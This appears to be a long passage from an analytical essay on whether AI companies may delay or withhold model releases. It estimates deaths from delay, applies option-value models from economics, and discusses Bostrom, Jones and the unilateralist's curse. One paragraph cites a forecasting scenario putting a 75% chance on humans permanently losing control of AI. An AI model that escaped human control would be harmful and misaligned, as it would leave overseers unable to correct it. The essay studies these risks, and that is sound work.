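The last factor is easier to think about as a number of days. If 5% of a 42-day delay reaches patients, treatments arrive 2.1 days later, and 17,000 lives are lost for each of those days. The table shows what happens when we change only this factor.

| Fraction of the delay that reaches patients | How much later treatments arrive | Deaths due to the delay |
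|---|---|---|
| 0 | No later | 0 |
| 1% | 0.42 days | 7,140 |
| 5% | 2.1 days | 35,700 |
| 25% | 10.5 days | 178,500 |
| 50% | 21 days | 357,000 |
| 100% | 42 days | 714,000 |

Doubling any of the four numbers doubles the estimate, but some are more certain than others. We know the daily deaths to within a few per cent, and the company knows how long it delayed. The 10% is much less certain. If Amodei's hopes for medicine are right, it is far too low, and raising it to 50% would bring the estimate back up to 178,500. But it is a guess about AI as a whole, so it is the same for every delay we judge. The fraction that reaches patients depends on the particular model and on what the company did with it during the delay, and it could plausibly be anywhere from nearly nothing to nearly everything. Two people who agree on all the other numbers can therefore still disagree about whether a six-week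 delay caused no deaths or 714,000.

"Prevent" is also too strong a word, since a treatment can only postpone death. The sum counts a treatment that gives a child 70 more years the same as one that gives a 90-year-old a few more months. A more careful estimate would count years of life. The sum also leaves out the deaths that a delay might prevent, so it shows only what is lost by waiting, and a delay may be well worth that loss.

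### From a release to a patient

A six-week delay in access to a new model can delay a medicine by six weeks, even if the medicine takes ten years to develop. Suppose a university team needs the model to find a molecule, the molecule to start a trial, and the trial results to get approval. If each step has to wait for the one before, a team that starts six weeks late will finish six weeks late, and patients will get the medicine six weeks later.

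Slack in the process reduces the fraction. The team may be able to use an older model or a rival's, in which case it loses only the difference between that model and the withheld one. The hospitals that run trials may already have more candidate drugs than they can test, so a molecule that arrived six weeks early would only have waited six weeks longer for a trial. Hospitals also have to buy new systems, check them and train staff to use them, and they can do much of this before the newest model is available. Bostrom himself doubts that AI systems just short of human level would reduce death rates quickly, because medical innovations must go through trials and then take more time to spread around the world.

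The fraction also depends on what the company does with a model it withholds from sale. If the model is still used in the company's laboratories, or in those of selected medical researchers, the fraction could be close to zero for drug discovery. It could still be high for a patient who would have described her symptoms to the model and learned that she needed to see a doctor that day. The fraction could even be negative if a hasty release would lead to an accident and hospitals would respond by switching off their AI systems for a year.

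Delaying a release is also different from slowing development. Amodei wants companies to slow the improvement of the models themselves, and he hopes this would gain a year or two before they reach critical levels of ability. Using the same figures of 170,000 deaths a day and 10%, one year puts about 6.2 million deaths at stake. If 5% of the slowdown reached patients, about 310,000 people would die because of it, and if half did, about 3.1 million would. The higher fraction is more plausible here than for a delayed release, because nobody, inside or outside the company, has the better model to work with. Amodei can fairly reply that he is asking for the time to prevent something worse. Comparing the two harms is a separate problem, as is deciding whether a death from waiting counts as irreversible in the same way as a catastrophe.

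The 5% can also be read as a probability. Perhaps a six-week delay usually makes no difference, because some later step would have held things up anyway, but has a one in twenty chance of setting things back the full six weeks. The expected number of deaths is still 35,700, but the most likely number is zero. A board that says "this delay will probably harm no one" could be correct and still be choosing an option with a very high expected death toll.

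The same method works for models whose main use isn't medical, but it starts from a different number. Withholding Mythos Preview does harm mainly by leaving software flaws unfixed, so the calculation would start from the number of damaging break-ins each day, and the last factor would depend on how many of the flaws Anthropic's partners repair on everyone else's behalf. It would be wrong to count a share of the world's cancer deaths against that decision merely because a cure for cancer is the most impressive thing AI might one day produce.

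### Half a century of argument about drug approval

Economists have studied a similar loss since the 1970s. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had injured thousands of babies, mostly outside the United States, Congress required manufacturers to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, Sam Peltzman (1973) found that the number of new drugs then fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He saw little evidence that the lost drugs were mainly ineffective, and he estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5% to 10% tax on their drug spending. Later economists found that pharmaceutical research also became less productive in Britain over those years, though less sharply, so the American law probably caused only part of the fall.

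Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, asked how strict the FDA should be when approving drugs. In a standard trial, a drug that does nothing has a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. A stricter test would approve fewer useless drugs, which have side effects, but reject more drugs that work. The researchers weighed these two mistakes using data on how much harm each disease does. For pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few good treatments, they found that the FDA should accept a false-approval rate of about 24% to 28%, roughly ten times the usual rate. For prostate cancer, which is usually much less deadly, the best rate was between 1.2% and 1.5%, so the usual standard was slightly too lax.

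This is a good argument against judging every restriction by one standard of caution. If waiting harms one group of people far more than another, a developer that makes both wait equally long is probably too strict with one or too lenient with the other. The developer might instead let cancer researchers use a model months before everyone else.

But the actual percentages cannot be applied to AI. People who take a drug for pancreatic cancer have the disease, so those who bear the side effects also stand to gain, and they can decide for themselves whether to take the chance. If a company releases a general-purpose model to help cancer patients, other people can use it to attack a water utility, whose customers may get nothing in return. On Hansson's view of risk, that difference matters a great deal. The regulator also has a trial with a known error rate, whereas nobody knows how often a developer's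 safety tests pass a model that turns out to be dangerous.

The comparison with Peltzman has a different weakness. The 1962 law applied to every company, so a patient couldn't buy the missing drug from a competitor. A developer's decision restricts only its own model, so the public loses much less than it would under a law if other companies offer something nearly as good.

### What people get from AI already

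If frontier models were already saving many lives, we would have more reason to think that a short delay does great harm. The best evidence so far shows real but limited gains. Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI reported in 2025 on nearly 40,000 patient visits. Clinicians with an AI assistant that checked their decisions made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, but their patients were not significantly more likely to say they felt better. OpenAI had an interest in the result, and errors are easier to reduce than deaths. The assistant ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and releasing the model six weeks later probably would not have delayed the clinics' use of it by six weeks.

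Other medical successes did not depend on the release of a frontier model. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read mammograms found 29% more cancers and had 44% fewer readings to do. Their software was built only for that task, so a delay to a general-purpose model would not have affected it. Insilico Medicine used AI to help develop a drug for a disease that scars the lungs, and in 2025 reported promising results from a trial with 71 patients. A trial of that size is only an early step, and future patients will have to wait for larger trials whether or not a new general-purpose model is released.

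An accelerationist can rightly reply that the value of future models may be very different from that of past ones. If a model can run most of a drug programme by itself, the evidence from Nairobi will be a poor guide. But that evidence suggests that anyone who puts the fraction at 50% or 100% for an ordinary release today needs to explain how the model differs from earlier ones.

Many people would also not notice if a new model came late. According to Pew Research Center (2026), 51% of American adults did not use AI chatbots in February 2026, while 24% used them daily. The number of people with something to lose is growing quickly. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) found that the share of Americans who never use AI fell from 51% in April 2025 to 38% that November in everyday life, and from 58% to 45% at work. NORC asked about AI in general and Pew about chatbots, which may explain why Pew's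 later figure is higher. Even non-users could lose something if their doctor or employer would have used the model.

How much a person loses by waiting also depends on what she has now. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the most to gain from superintelligence arriving early, since they have less time to wait and less to lose. Something similar may be true of less advanced systems. A patient in a rich city who can see a specialist tomorrow loses little when a medical model arrives late. In a clinic with one overworked doctor, the model might be the closest available substitute for a second opinion. So a company that counts only its paying customers when it estimates the harm from a delay is likely to miss the people it harms most.

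### What the public says about pace

If most people would rather wait, a company that delays releasing AI has a better answer to someone who complains on the public's behalf. Most people in the United States do say that AI is moving too fast. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reports a February survey of 5,119 adults in which 63% said AI is advancing "too quickly", 19% "at about the right pace" and 2% "too slowly". Respondents could also choose "not sure". AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, found similar results. In that poll, 64% said too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026).

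These questions did not mention any cost of going slower. Two other surveys did, and the majorities were larger. Vigers and Lall's *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* reports that in a nationally representative Gallup survey, 80% wanted the government to keep its safety and security rules even if AI then developed "more slowly", while 9% preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules. The Daily Beast's *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (2025) reports that in a 2025 Axios Harris poll, 77% wanted companies to get AI right even if progress was slower, while 23% wanted rapid progress despite possible mistakes. Both questions make the cautious answer attractive, since hardly anyone wants mistakes, and "more slowly" describes the cost mildly. If the questions had said that some patients would die waiting, I would expect some people to answer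 differently, though perhaps not enough to change the majority.

People who want AI to slow down don't necessarily want companies to keep it from them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 adults in September, found that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it, and that most think it can lead to medical and scientific breakthroughs. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. A temporary ban on more powerful systems beat no regulation by 63% to 17%, but lost to mandatory safety standards by 66% to 21%. The institute used volunteers from online panels and tends to favour caution, so the exact percentages may be unreliable. The reversal is harder to attribute to these biases, because the same people answered both questions. It suggests that much of the support for stopping AI comes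 from people who would accept it if it were made safe.

They also do not want the company to fill that role alone. The same voters preferred government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%, and only 16% of Gallup's respondents thought each company should be allowed to make its own rules. A developer can therefore cite the polls to support going slowly, but the same polls count against letting it decide how slowly.

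The surveys are even less useful for finding out what the people with the most to lose would want. On Bostrom's argument, older people should be the most impatient. The AI Policy Institute found instead that 73% of voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those under 35. But in the poll that the Los Angeles Times reported, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60, and The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports a third poll in which 65% of those under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over. The questions and samples differ, so it would be unwise to conclude much about age from any one poll. All of these polls also surveyed only Americans. About 3 million people die in the United States each year, roughly 5% of the world's deaths, so if the estimate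 of lost lives is even roughly right, most of the people who would die live outside the country where these polls were conducted.

### Losses without names

If a company releases a model and somebody uses it to shut down a hospital, investigators can examine the records, journalists can name the patients who died, and their families can sue. Suppose the company instead delays the model by six weeks, and treatments arrive 2.1 days late as a result. About 357,000 people die in those 2.1 days, and the treatments would have saved one in ten of them, or 35,700 people. Nobody will ever find out who they were. To know whether her father was one of them, a daughter would need to know which treatment would have saved him and when it would have arrived without the delay. Amodei can say that a cure came too late for his father only because the cure eventually came, and even then it would be hard to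 identify the decision that delayed it.

Before the company decides, the victims of a release are as anonymous as those of a delay. Afterwards, only a mistaken release produces evidence and people who are angry about it, so companies and governments learn from mistaken releases but not from mistaken delays. Critics of drug regulation have long argued that this imbalance makes officials too cautious, because the public blames them for a drug that kills but rarely for one that arrives late.

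The same may not be true of AI companies, because a company that delays a popular model loses money every day and loses customers to its rivals. Its incentives may well push it towards releasing too early. The regulator's bias is more likely to appear where a restriction costs the company almost nothing, such as when it refuses to answer biology questions that only a few hundred researchers would ask. The company would be blamed if its answers contributed to a disaster, but it would hardly notice the sales it lost by refusing.

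The test for telling forbearance from gatekeeping started with a particular person who objects. Here there is no such person to ask, so someone else has to make the case. A patients' association could do this for everyone with a given disease, since each of them faces the risk that the treatment will come too late, even though nobody will know which of them it came too late for. To give the association something specific to dispute, the company would have to write down its four numbers and its reasons for them before it decides, and set a date on which the restriction ends unless it can justify an extension.

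The company can also partly check its most uncertain number afterwards by asking the laboratories and hospitals that wanted the model what they did while they waited. If most of them used another model and lost a day or two, little of the delay is likely to reach patients. If most shelved their projects, the company has badly underestimated the harm from the delay and should give them access sooner next time.

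## Weighing a delayed benefit against a harm that cannot be undone

A company cannot decide whether to delay a model just by estimating how many people the delay might kill, since a release might kill people too. The obvious method is to multiply the possible harm of release by its probability, subtract that from the benefits, and release the model if anything is left. Defenders of restraint object that this method ignores whether a mistake can be reversed. A company that wrongly withholds a model can release it next year, but it cannot take back weights it has published or undo a catastrophe the model causes. They argue that a company should therefore sometimes wait, even when the expected benefits of release exceed the expected harm.

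Economists worked out in the 1970s when this argument succeeds. It needs one condition that people who favour delay often forget to mention.

### The value of finding out first

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that could be developed now or later, when its future value as wilderness is uncertain and development cannot be undone. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, used the example of a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He proved that a planner who replaces each uncertain quantity with its average will make irreversible choices too often, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

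The result is easy to derive for an AI model. Suppose there are two periods, this year and next year. A released model brings a benefit *b* in each year that people have it. There is a probability *p* that the model is dangerous, and releasing a dangerous model causes a single loss *L*. Nobody can take back a release. If the company releases the model now, the expected value is

2*b* − *pL*.

Now suppose the company waits a year and in that time finds out for certain whether the model is dangerous. If it is, the company never releases it and the value is zero. If it is safe, which has probability 1 − *p*, the company releases it and people get one year's benefit. So waiting is worth (1 − *p*)*b*, and it beats releasing now when

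*pL* > *b*(1 + *p*).

The left side is the expected loss from releasing now. The right side is what people give up by waiting, which is this year's benefit and, if the model turns out to be dangerous, next year's too.

Take *b* = 10, *p* = 0.05 and *L* = 300, in whatever units the reader likes.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 2 × 10 − 0.05 × 300 | 5 |
| Wait a year, find out, then decide | 0.95 × 10 | 9.5 |
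| Never release | – | 0 |

A board that compares only releasing the model now with never releasing it sees 5 against 0 and releases it. Its numbers are correct, but its decision is a mistake because it left out the best choice. People often defend a release in the same way, by showing that the benefits outweigh the risks, but this shows only that releasing the model now is better than never releasing it.

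Option value is the extra value of waiting, which comes from keeping a choice open until more is known. The OECD says that it requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn more. People forget the last condition. If the company waits a year and learns nothing, it faces the same 5% chance of the same loss with only one year of benefit left, so releasing the model is now worth 10 − 15 = −5. Its best remaining choice is to shelve the model, which is worth 0, so it has lost the 5 it could have had by not waiting.

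*The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the case for keeping options open holds more widely than economists had recognised. But even when waiting would bring new information, the case fails if people are very unwilling to give up benefits now for benefits later. A patient who will not live until next year is an extreme example.

### How much the wait has to teach

No company can find out for certain that a model is safe. Suppose instead that a year of testing would catch a fraction *d* of dangers, and that the company releases the model if it finds nothing. Compared with perfect testing, the company now sometimes releases a dangerous model a year late, which yields 10 − 300 = −290. This happens with probability 0.05 × (1 − *d*), so the value of waiting falls to

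9.5 − 14.5(1 − *d*).

This beats the 5 from releasing now only if *d* is more than about 0.69. A test that catches 80% of dangers makes the wait worth 6.6, but one that catches half makes it worth only 2.25. In general, waiting is better when

*p* × *d* × (*L* − *b*) > *b*.

Delaying a model for a year is justified only if the chance that the delay prevents a disaster, multiplied by the harm avoided, is greater than the benefit people lose by getting the model late. An evaluator can apply this test to any company that says it is delaying for safety. If the company cannot say what it expects the delay to prevent, it has not given a reason to wait.

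Testing can also reject safe systems. If it wrongly rejects a fifth of them, *d* has to be above 0.82 before waiting is worthwhile. Both thresholds are hard to meet. In one model in his 2026 paper on timing, Bostrom assumes that a system with a 20% chance of causing catastrophe would pass any one safety test 80% of the time. He also warns that a test's value depends on whether the people in charge will let the result change their decision. If a company has already promised investors a launch date, *d* may be zero however good the tests are.

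The source of the knowledge also matters. Fisher and Hanemann (1985) point out in *Quasi-Option Value* that Arrow and Fisher had in mind information that arrives with time whether or not anyone develops the land. That assumption is doubtful for AI. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) distinguish learning by waiting from learning by doing, where people discover what a technology does by scaling it up. If a company can find out how people misuse a model only by letting people use it, the company will learn very little by keeping the model in the laboratory for a year.

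A small release may then be best. Suppose the company gives a hosted model to a tenth of its users for the first year, and that both the benefit and any damage shrink to a tenth. The first year is worth 1 − 0.05 × 30 = −0.5. If the company learns from that year whether the model is dangerous, the second is worth 9.5 as before, for a total of 9. That is nearly as good as perfect lab testing and much better than releasing to everyone at once. But it works only for a model that the company can switch off, because weights given to a tenth of users will soon reach the rest, as Meta found with LLaMA.

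A delay can still be worthwhile if we learn nothing from it, provided the world becomes safer while we wait. This is a large part of the case for restricting Claude Mythos Preview, since Anthropic's partners can use the time to repair their software. In the example, releasing next year without learning anything is worth 10 − 0.05*L*. That is better than releasing now only if the repairs reduce *L* from 300 to below 100, so the partners would have to prevent more than two thirds of the damage.

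*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a whole laboratory, and the result again depends on what the laboratory does with the time. The scenario's numbers come from the judgments of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, rather than from measurements. Development at full speed carries a 75% chance that humans permanently lose control of AI. If the laboratory first puts all its computing power into safety research and then resumes development at the old pace, the risk falls to 8%. Because its computing power doubles every six months, a laboratory that starts a year late can keep to the original path with an eighth of its computers instead of half, and can put the rest into more safety work. Customers lose all the value of the laboratory's services in the first two years, and 13% of the total value over five years.

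The 8% depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured this. If the research is less than 57% as productive as his scenario assumes, no policy can keep the monthly risk under his ceiling without delaying development by more than a year. He also considers a pause in which all computing power serves customers. In his model, the laboratory learns nothing about safety during such a pause, and the models already in use still pose a risk.

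### Deaths during a delay are permanent too

An accelerationist can object that the argument treats only the losses from a catastrophe as irreversible, when the deaths that occur while a company tests its model are irreversible too. We can represent those deaths by subtracting a further loss *D* from the value of waiting. In the example with perfect testing, waiting is then worth 9.5 − *D*, so it beats releasing now only if *D* is less than 4.5.

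This is right, provided no deaths are counted twice. If *b* already includes the lives the model would have saved in its first year, *D* should be zero. If the company instead based *b* on sales or hours saved, *D* may be the largest number in the calculation.

The objection does not remove the asymmetry, because "irreversible" can describe either a harm or a decision. A death during a delay is an irreversible harm, but the decision to delay is easy to reverse. The company can release the model later if the evidence supports it, but once it publishes the weights, it cannot take them back, whatever it learns. Option value comes from being able to act on new information, so it depends on whether the decision can be reversed. The deaths still count in full, but their permanence does not cancel the value of learning more before release.

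Whether a delay is worth the lives lost to it depends on the danger it averts. If a six-week delay leads to the 35,700 deaths estimated earlier, it would save as many lives as it loses, on average, by removing a one in 1,000 chance of a disaster that would kill 35.7 million people. That might be justified for a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but it would be a terrible choice for one whose worst plausible misuse is a wave of fraud.

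Delay can also leave people unprotected. If a new model would help hospitals defend their computers, delaying it leaves them exposed for longer to attackers who use older models. Gan separates the danger of having today's models in use, which grows every month, from the danger of each step to a stronger model. Slowing down spreads the same steps over more months, so it increases the first danger, and it reduces the second only if the laboratory uses the time to make the steps safer.

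A company's lead over its competitors is also something it can spend only once. Bostrom thinks that a pause by the leading developer is relatively attractive, partly because it ends by itself when somebody catches up. But a company that uses up a three-month lead on a model that turns out to be harmless will not have those months when a more dangerous one arrives. He adds that if a pause comes too early, people may conclude that it was pointless and refuse to pause again. (If a rival releases something similar during the wait, the company loses much of what it was waiting for, but that problem needs separate treatment.)

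The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has made a broader version of this complaint against precaution. Under strong forms of the precautionary principle, nobody should go ahead with an activity that might cause serious harm until someone has shown that it is safe. Sunstein answers that holding back might cause serious harm too, so the principle forbids both options and gives no guidance. It seems to give guidance only because people look at some of the risks and ignore the others. For example, someone who is thinking about the side effects of a new drug may not be thinking about the patients who have to do without it.

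Sunstein's argument refutes the claim that "this might be irreversible, so we must wait" when no further reason is given. It is a much weaker objection to the two-period model, which can include losses on both sides and sometimes supports immediate release. Sunstein accepts a narrower kind of precaution against catastrophic and irreversible harms, as long as the people applying it also consider its downsides.

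### How Bostrom reached two answers

Bostrom has written one paper that seems to favour almost unlimited delay and another that seems to favour haste. In the first, *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated that humanity loses more than ten trillion potential lives for each second it delays settling other stars, even if only biological humans can live there. He still concluded that reducing the risk of extinction matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a delay of several decades wastes a tiny part of the future, whereas extinction wastes all of it. If the future lasts a billion years, one percent of it is ten million years, and Bostrom says that reducing extinction risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over ten million years.

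The same paper notes that things change if we care only about people who exist now or will come to exist anyway. They will not be around in ten million years, and many of them will die during even a short delay. His 2026 paper takes up that view and works out how long such people should want to wait. Suppose the probability of catastrophe starts at *p*₀ and falls at a constant rate *r*. Before superintelligence each person has a yearly risk of death *m*₀ of 1 in 40, and after a successful launch the risk drops to *m*₁, or 1 in 1,400. Life expectancy is longest if the launch comes after

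*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

years, or immediately if that is negative. At that moment, another year of safety research would reduce the chance of dying in the launch by about as much as another year of waiting would increase the chance of dying before it. Starting from a 20% risk of catastrophe, the formula gives these waits.

| Fall in the risk each year | Best wait |
|---|---|
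| 5% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 30% | 3.2 years |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

(The 10% fall is relative, so 20% drops to 18% in the first year.) The longest waits come when research moves at an intermediate speed, because slow research achieves too little to justify the deaths during the wait, and very fast research is soon finished. This agrees with the two-period model, in which a delay has value only if it accomplishes something.

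The result also depends heavily on how much longer people would live. If success raised life expectancy from 40 years to only 60, instead of 1,400, the best wait in the second row would rise from 8 months to almost 11 years. So a person who accepts Bostrom's method but doubts that superintelligence will cure ageing should favour a much longer wait than he does.

When a critic objected that the paper assumes away most of the moral problems, Bostrom replied that its view of ethics is only part of his own, more complicated view. The two papers are therefore consistent. Waiting is nearly always right if future generations count equally and it reduces the risk of extinction at all, but if only existing people count, waiting is right for a few months or years, and sometimes not at all.

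The second paper is more relevant to the restrictions that AI companies actually impose. Almost nobody thinks that a six-week delay to a chatbot changes the chance that humanity survives. If a delay does not change that chance, its defender cannot appeal to the billions of years discussed in *Astronomical Waste*, and has to show that the delay is good for people alive now.

### How Jones's assumptions change the answer

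In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks how much extinction risk people should accept in return for economic growth. In his first model, AI raises growth to 10% a year, and each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. People should keep using it until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 10% divided by 1% is ten. A year of life for an American is worth about $250,000 today, roughly six times the average American's annual consumption of $40,000, so on these numbers people should use AI for a while.

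How long people should use AI depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. If each doubling of income is worth as much to them as the one before, they should use it for 40 years, which would make them 55 times richer but carry a one in three chance of extinction. If each doubling is worth half as much as the one before, they should stop after four and a half years, at a total risk of 4%. If AI carries a 2% risk each year instead of 1%, they should not use it at all in either case, because the ratio is then only five. Jones says that he made up both risk figures, so the choice between 40 years of AI and none can depend on a guess about danger.

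In his second model, people face a single risk, at the moment they adopt AI. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

| Value of each doubling of income | 10% growth | 10% growth, and the death rate halves | Unlimited wealth, same death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearly the same as the last | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Half the last | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| A quarter of the last | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

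People who already live comfortably gain little from more wealth, so even an unlimited amount would justify only a small risk of death. Longer life can justify a larger risk because, as a slide by Jones (2025) puts it, "Each person dies from cancer or dies from A.I." If AI would double life expectancy from 100 years to 200, it makes sense to accept a substantial risk of dying from it. A company that uses this argument for releasing a model quickly has to show that the model will extend lives, since selling people more software would count only as more wealth.

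Jones also reaches a result that seems to contradict Bostrom's 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste*, in which concern for future people was the reason for patience. Jones finds that if AI halves the death rate, giving more weight to future generations makes it right to accept a risk of over 90%, because all of those generations would live longer. The conclusions differ because Jones assumes that people either use AI now or never have it, so turning it down deprives every later generation. Bostrom assumes they can have it later, so later generations lose almost nothing through caution.

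Jones's model, like the board that compared 5 with 0, leaves out the option to delay. He acknowledges in his conclusion that it may be best to delay AI until the risk is lower. Houlden (2024), in *'The AI Dilemma'*, added pauses to the model and later found an error in the code that calculated them. In the corrected version, a pause is the best choice for some values where it was not in the original.

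A later paper by Jones, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), estimates that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 to each person. If the value shrinks in proportion, cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point is worth about $10,000. A delay that did this for everyone would be worthwhile unless it cost the average person more than $10,000 in lost benefits, and few delays of a few weeks could cost that much. Jones applies his estimates to spending rather than delay, and concludes that in most of his scenarios it would be worth spending at least 1% of national income every year on reducing the danger from AI, even without counting future generations. If a company delays a model but doesn't increase its spending on safety, people lose the benefits of earlier release and the company doesn't fund the additional work that would reduce the danger.

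### Does the asymmetry give a company standing?

A defender of restraint can say that the asymmetry matters for who may decide to wait, as well as for whether waiting is a good decision. If a company publishes a model's weights, no parliament can later undo the release. If the company waits, a parliament can still order a release, forbid one or set conditions. On this view, a company that waits leaves the public's decision open and merely prevents anyone, including itself, from making it too early.

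This argument has some force, but the company has already made much of the decision by choosing the numbers. In the two-period example, waiting was better when *p* was 5%. If *p* is 3%, releasing now is worth 11 and waiting is worth 9.7. The better option changes at about 3.4%, and probably nobody outside the company can tell whether *p* for a new model is above or below that. The company also estimated *L*, decided how good its tests were and picked the length of the wait. It exercised a good deal of power in making these choices, even if it says it only postponed the decision.

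Even if better measurements led everyone to agree about *p* and *L*, people would still have reason to want different waits. Jones points out that poor people should accept more risk than rich people in return for growth, because they need the money more, and Bostrom says much the same of people who are old or ill. Somebody would therefore still have to decide whose interests come first. People usually want to settle that kind of question by voting, and the asymmetry does not show that a chief executive should settle it for them.

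The company's own interests could also distort its choice. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, finds that people who care only about their own survival should take bigger gambles with AI than would be best for humanity. This gives the public a reason to be more suspicious of a private decision to release than of a private decision to wait. Koh and Sanguanmoo make the point more precisely, with a model in which a company gains more than society does if a technology goes well, or suffers less if it goes badly, and knows at least as much as the regulator. The best policy in their model is a speed limit that the regulator revises as it learns more, with the company free to go slower. If the company does go slower, society does at least as well as if the regulator had chosen the speed, so it is usually wise to let such a company hold back.

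A company's choice to delay a release is useful evidence that the delay is justified if the company is the party more eager to release. Its caution deserves some trust when it holds back its most profitable model, because it is giving something up, but refusing questions from a few hundred biologists is weak evidence because the company loses hardly anything. A company might also call a delay a safety measure when the product isn't ready.

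Suppose a driver comes to a bridge after a flood, thinks it looks unsafe, and parks his car across the road. He has no authority to close the road, but few people would object if he rang the police and held up traffic for ten minutes until they came, because the waiting drivers could still cross later, while a car falling into the river could not be undone. But suppose he never rings the police, and a week later he is still turning back traffic, including ambulances. Even if he is right about the bridge, he is now deciding who may use the road, and other drivers are entitled to ask what gives him the authority to do so.

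The asymmetry gives a company some standing to withhold a model, but only for a short time and only as a stand-in for the public. A provisional decision needs less authority than a final one, because someone with better authority can correct it. Releasing weights is always final, so the symmetry claim is wrong that a short delay is equivalent. But the company has to give the public a real chance to take over the decision. If nobody outside the company knows the model exists, or if nobody outside has the power to order its release, the delay keeps the option of release open only for the company.

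The length of the delay has to match what the company expects to learn. Bostrom describes how a pause can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. Each time the launch date arrives, "not today" still looks sensible to the people in charge, and by the next date they may have been replaced by others with their own reasons to wait. Option value cannot justify a permanent pause, because it comes from the possibility of releasing the model later. In the two-period example, a company that never releases gets 0 rather than the 9.5 from waiting. The company may still have good reasons to shelve the model, but it can no longer say that it is only waiting for someone with more right to decide.

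## What one company's restraint achieves when others can release

A company may withhold a model until somebody with more right to decide takes over, but a competitor may decide first. Withholding restricts only the company's own model and leaves every other developer free to release theirs. If even one rival publishes the weights of an equally capable model, everybody has that capability, whatever the cautious company does.

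This difference counts against the symmetry claim even for people who consider doing harm and allowing it morally equivalent. But it disappears if all the developers withhold together, which is more likely than it first seems.

### One mistake in five

Suppose five developers have models of about the same ability, and publishing any of the models' weights would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question honestly and independently, and has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding that publication is safe. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the chance that at least one publishes is about 41%.

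Now suppose publication would do more good than harm, and each developer has a 10% chance of wrongly holding back. The public goes without only if all five hold back, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. A group tends to do something too often when any one of its well-meaning members can do it alone. Similarly, the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the prize. In the example, the developer that publishes is the most optimistic of the five, and the most optimistic of several estimates tends to be too high, even if nobody is greedy or reckless.

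The 10% is invented, but the model in the paper gives similar results. Each party's estimate of an act's value is the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. If the true value is −1, each party has a 16% chance of thinking the act worthwhile. The chance that at least one party goes ahead is about 50% with four parties and 58% with five. If the true value is +1, the chance that all five hold back is 0.01%.

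Bostrom and colleagues recommend that anyone in this position ask what the act would be worth if everybody else had considered it and decided against it, because only then does one party's decision to act change anything. For a party that starts with no idea whether the act is good or bad, they calculate that it should act only if its own estimate of the act's value is above 0.54 when one other party could also act, or above 1 when three others could. So a developer with three capable rivals should not publish if its estimate is only slightly favourable.

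The size of the curse depends on how many developers could release. With a 10% chance of error in either direction, the probabilities are as follows.

| Developers able to release | At least one wrongly releases | All wrongly withhold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 19% | 1% |
| 3 | 27% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 20 | 88% | Practically zero |

A single developer with no rivals is as likely to err one way as the other, and the structural argument does not support its restraint. Anthropic may have been in that position when it announced Claude Mythos Preview, but not for long. Britain's AI Security Institute reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, dates the release of GPT-5.5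 to 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. Although the two models were not necessarily equals and OpenAI kept control of its own by hosting it, a developer that thinks it has no rivals should probably expect one soon.

The number of developers who can build a model with a given level of ability grows over time. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) cites an estimate that the cost of training a model to a given level falls by a factor of about 1,000 in five years. Five cautious companies may therefore keep a dangerous ability out of circulation this year but fail to in three years, even if all five still withhold it, because other developers may be able to build it by then.

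Some people doubt that the unilateralist's curse is harmful. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* cites a concession in the original paper that history does not clearly show the world would have gone better if everyone had deferred to the group. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of the officials who could have leaked them presumably thought leaking them was wrong. Bostrom and colleagues answer that people may have been too deferential in the past for other reasons, in which case the curse pushed them in a useful direction. The objection seems strongest when everyone in a group has the same reason to keep quiet, as those officials did and as AI companies may.

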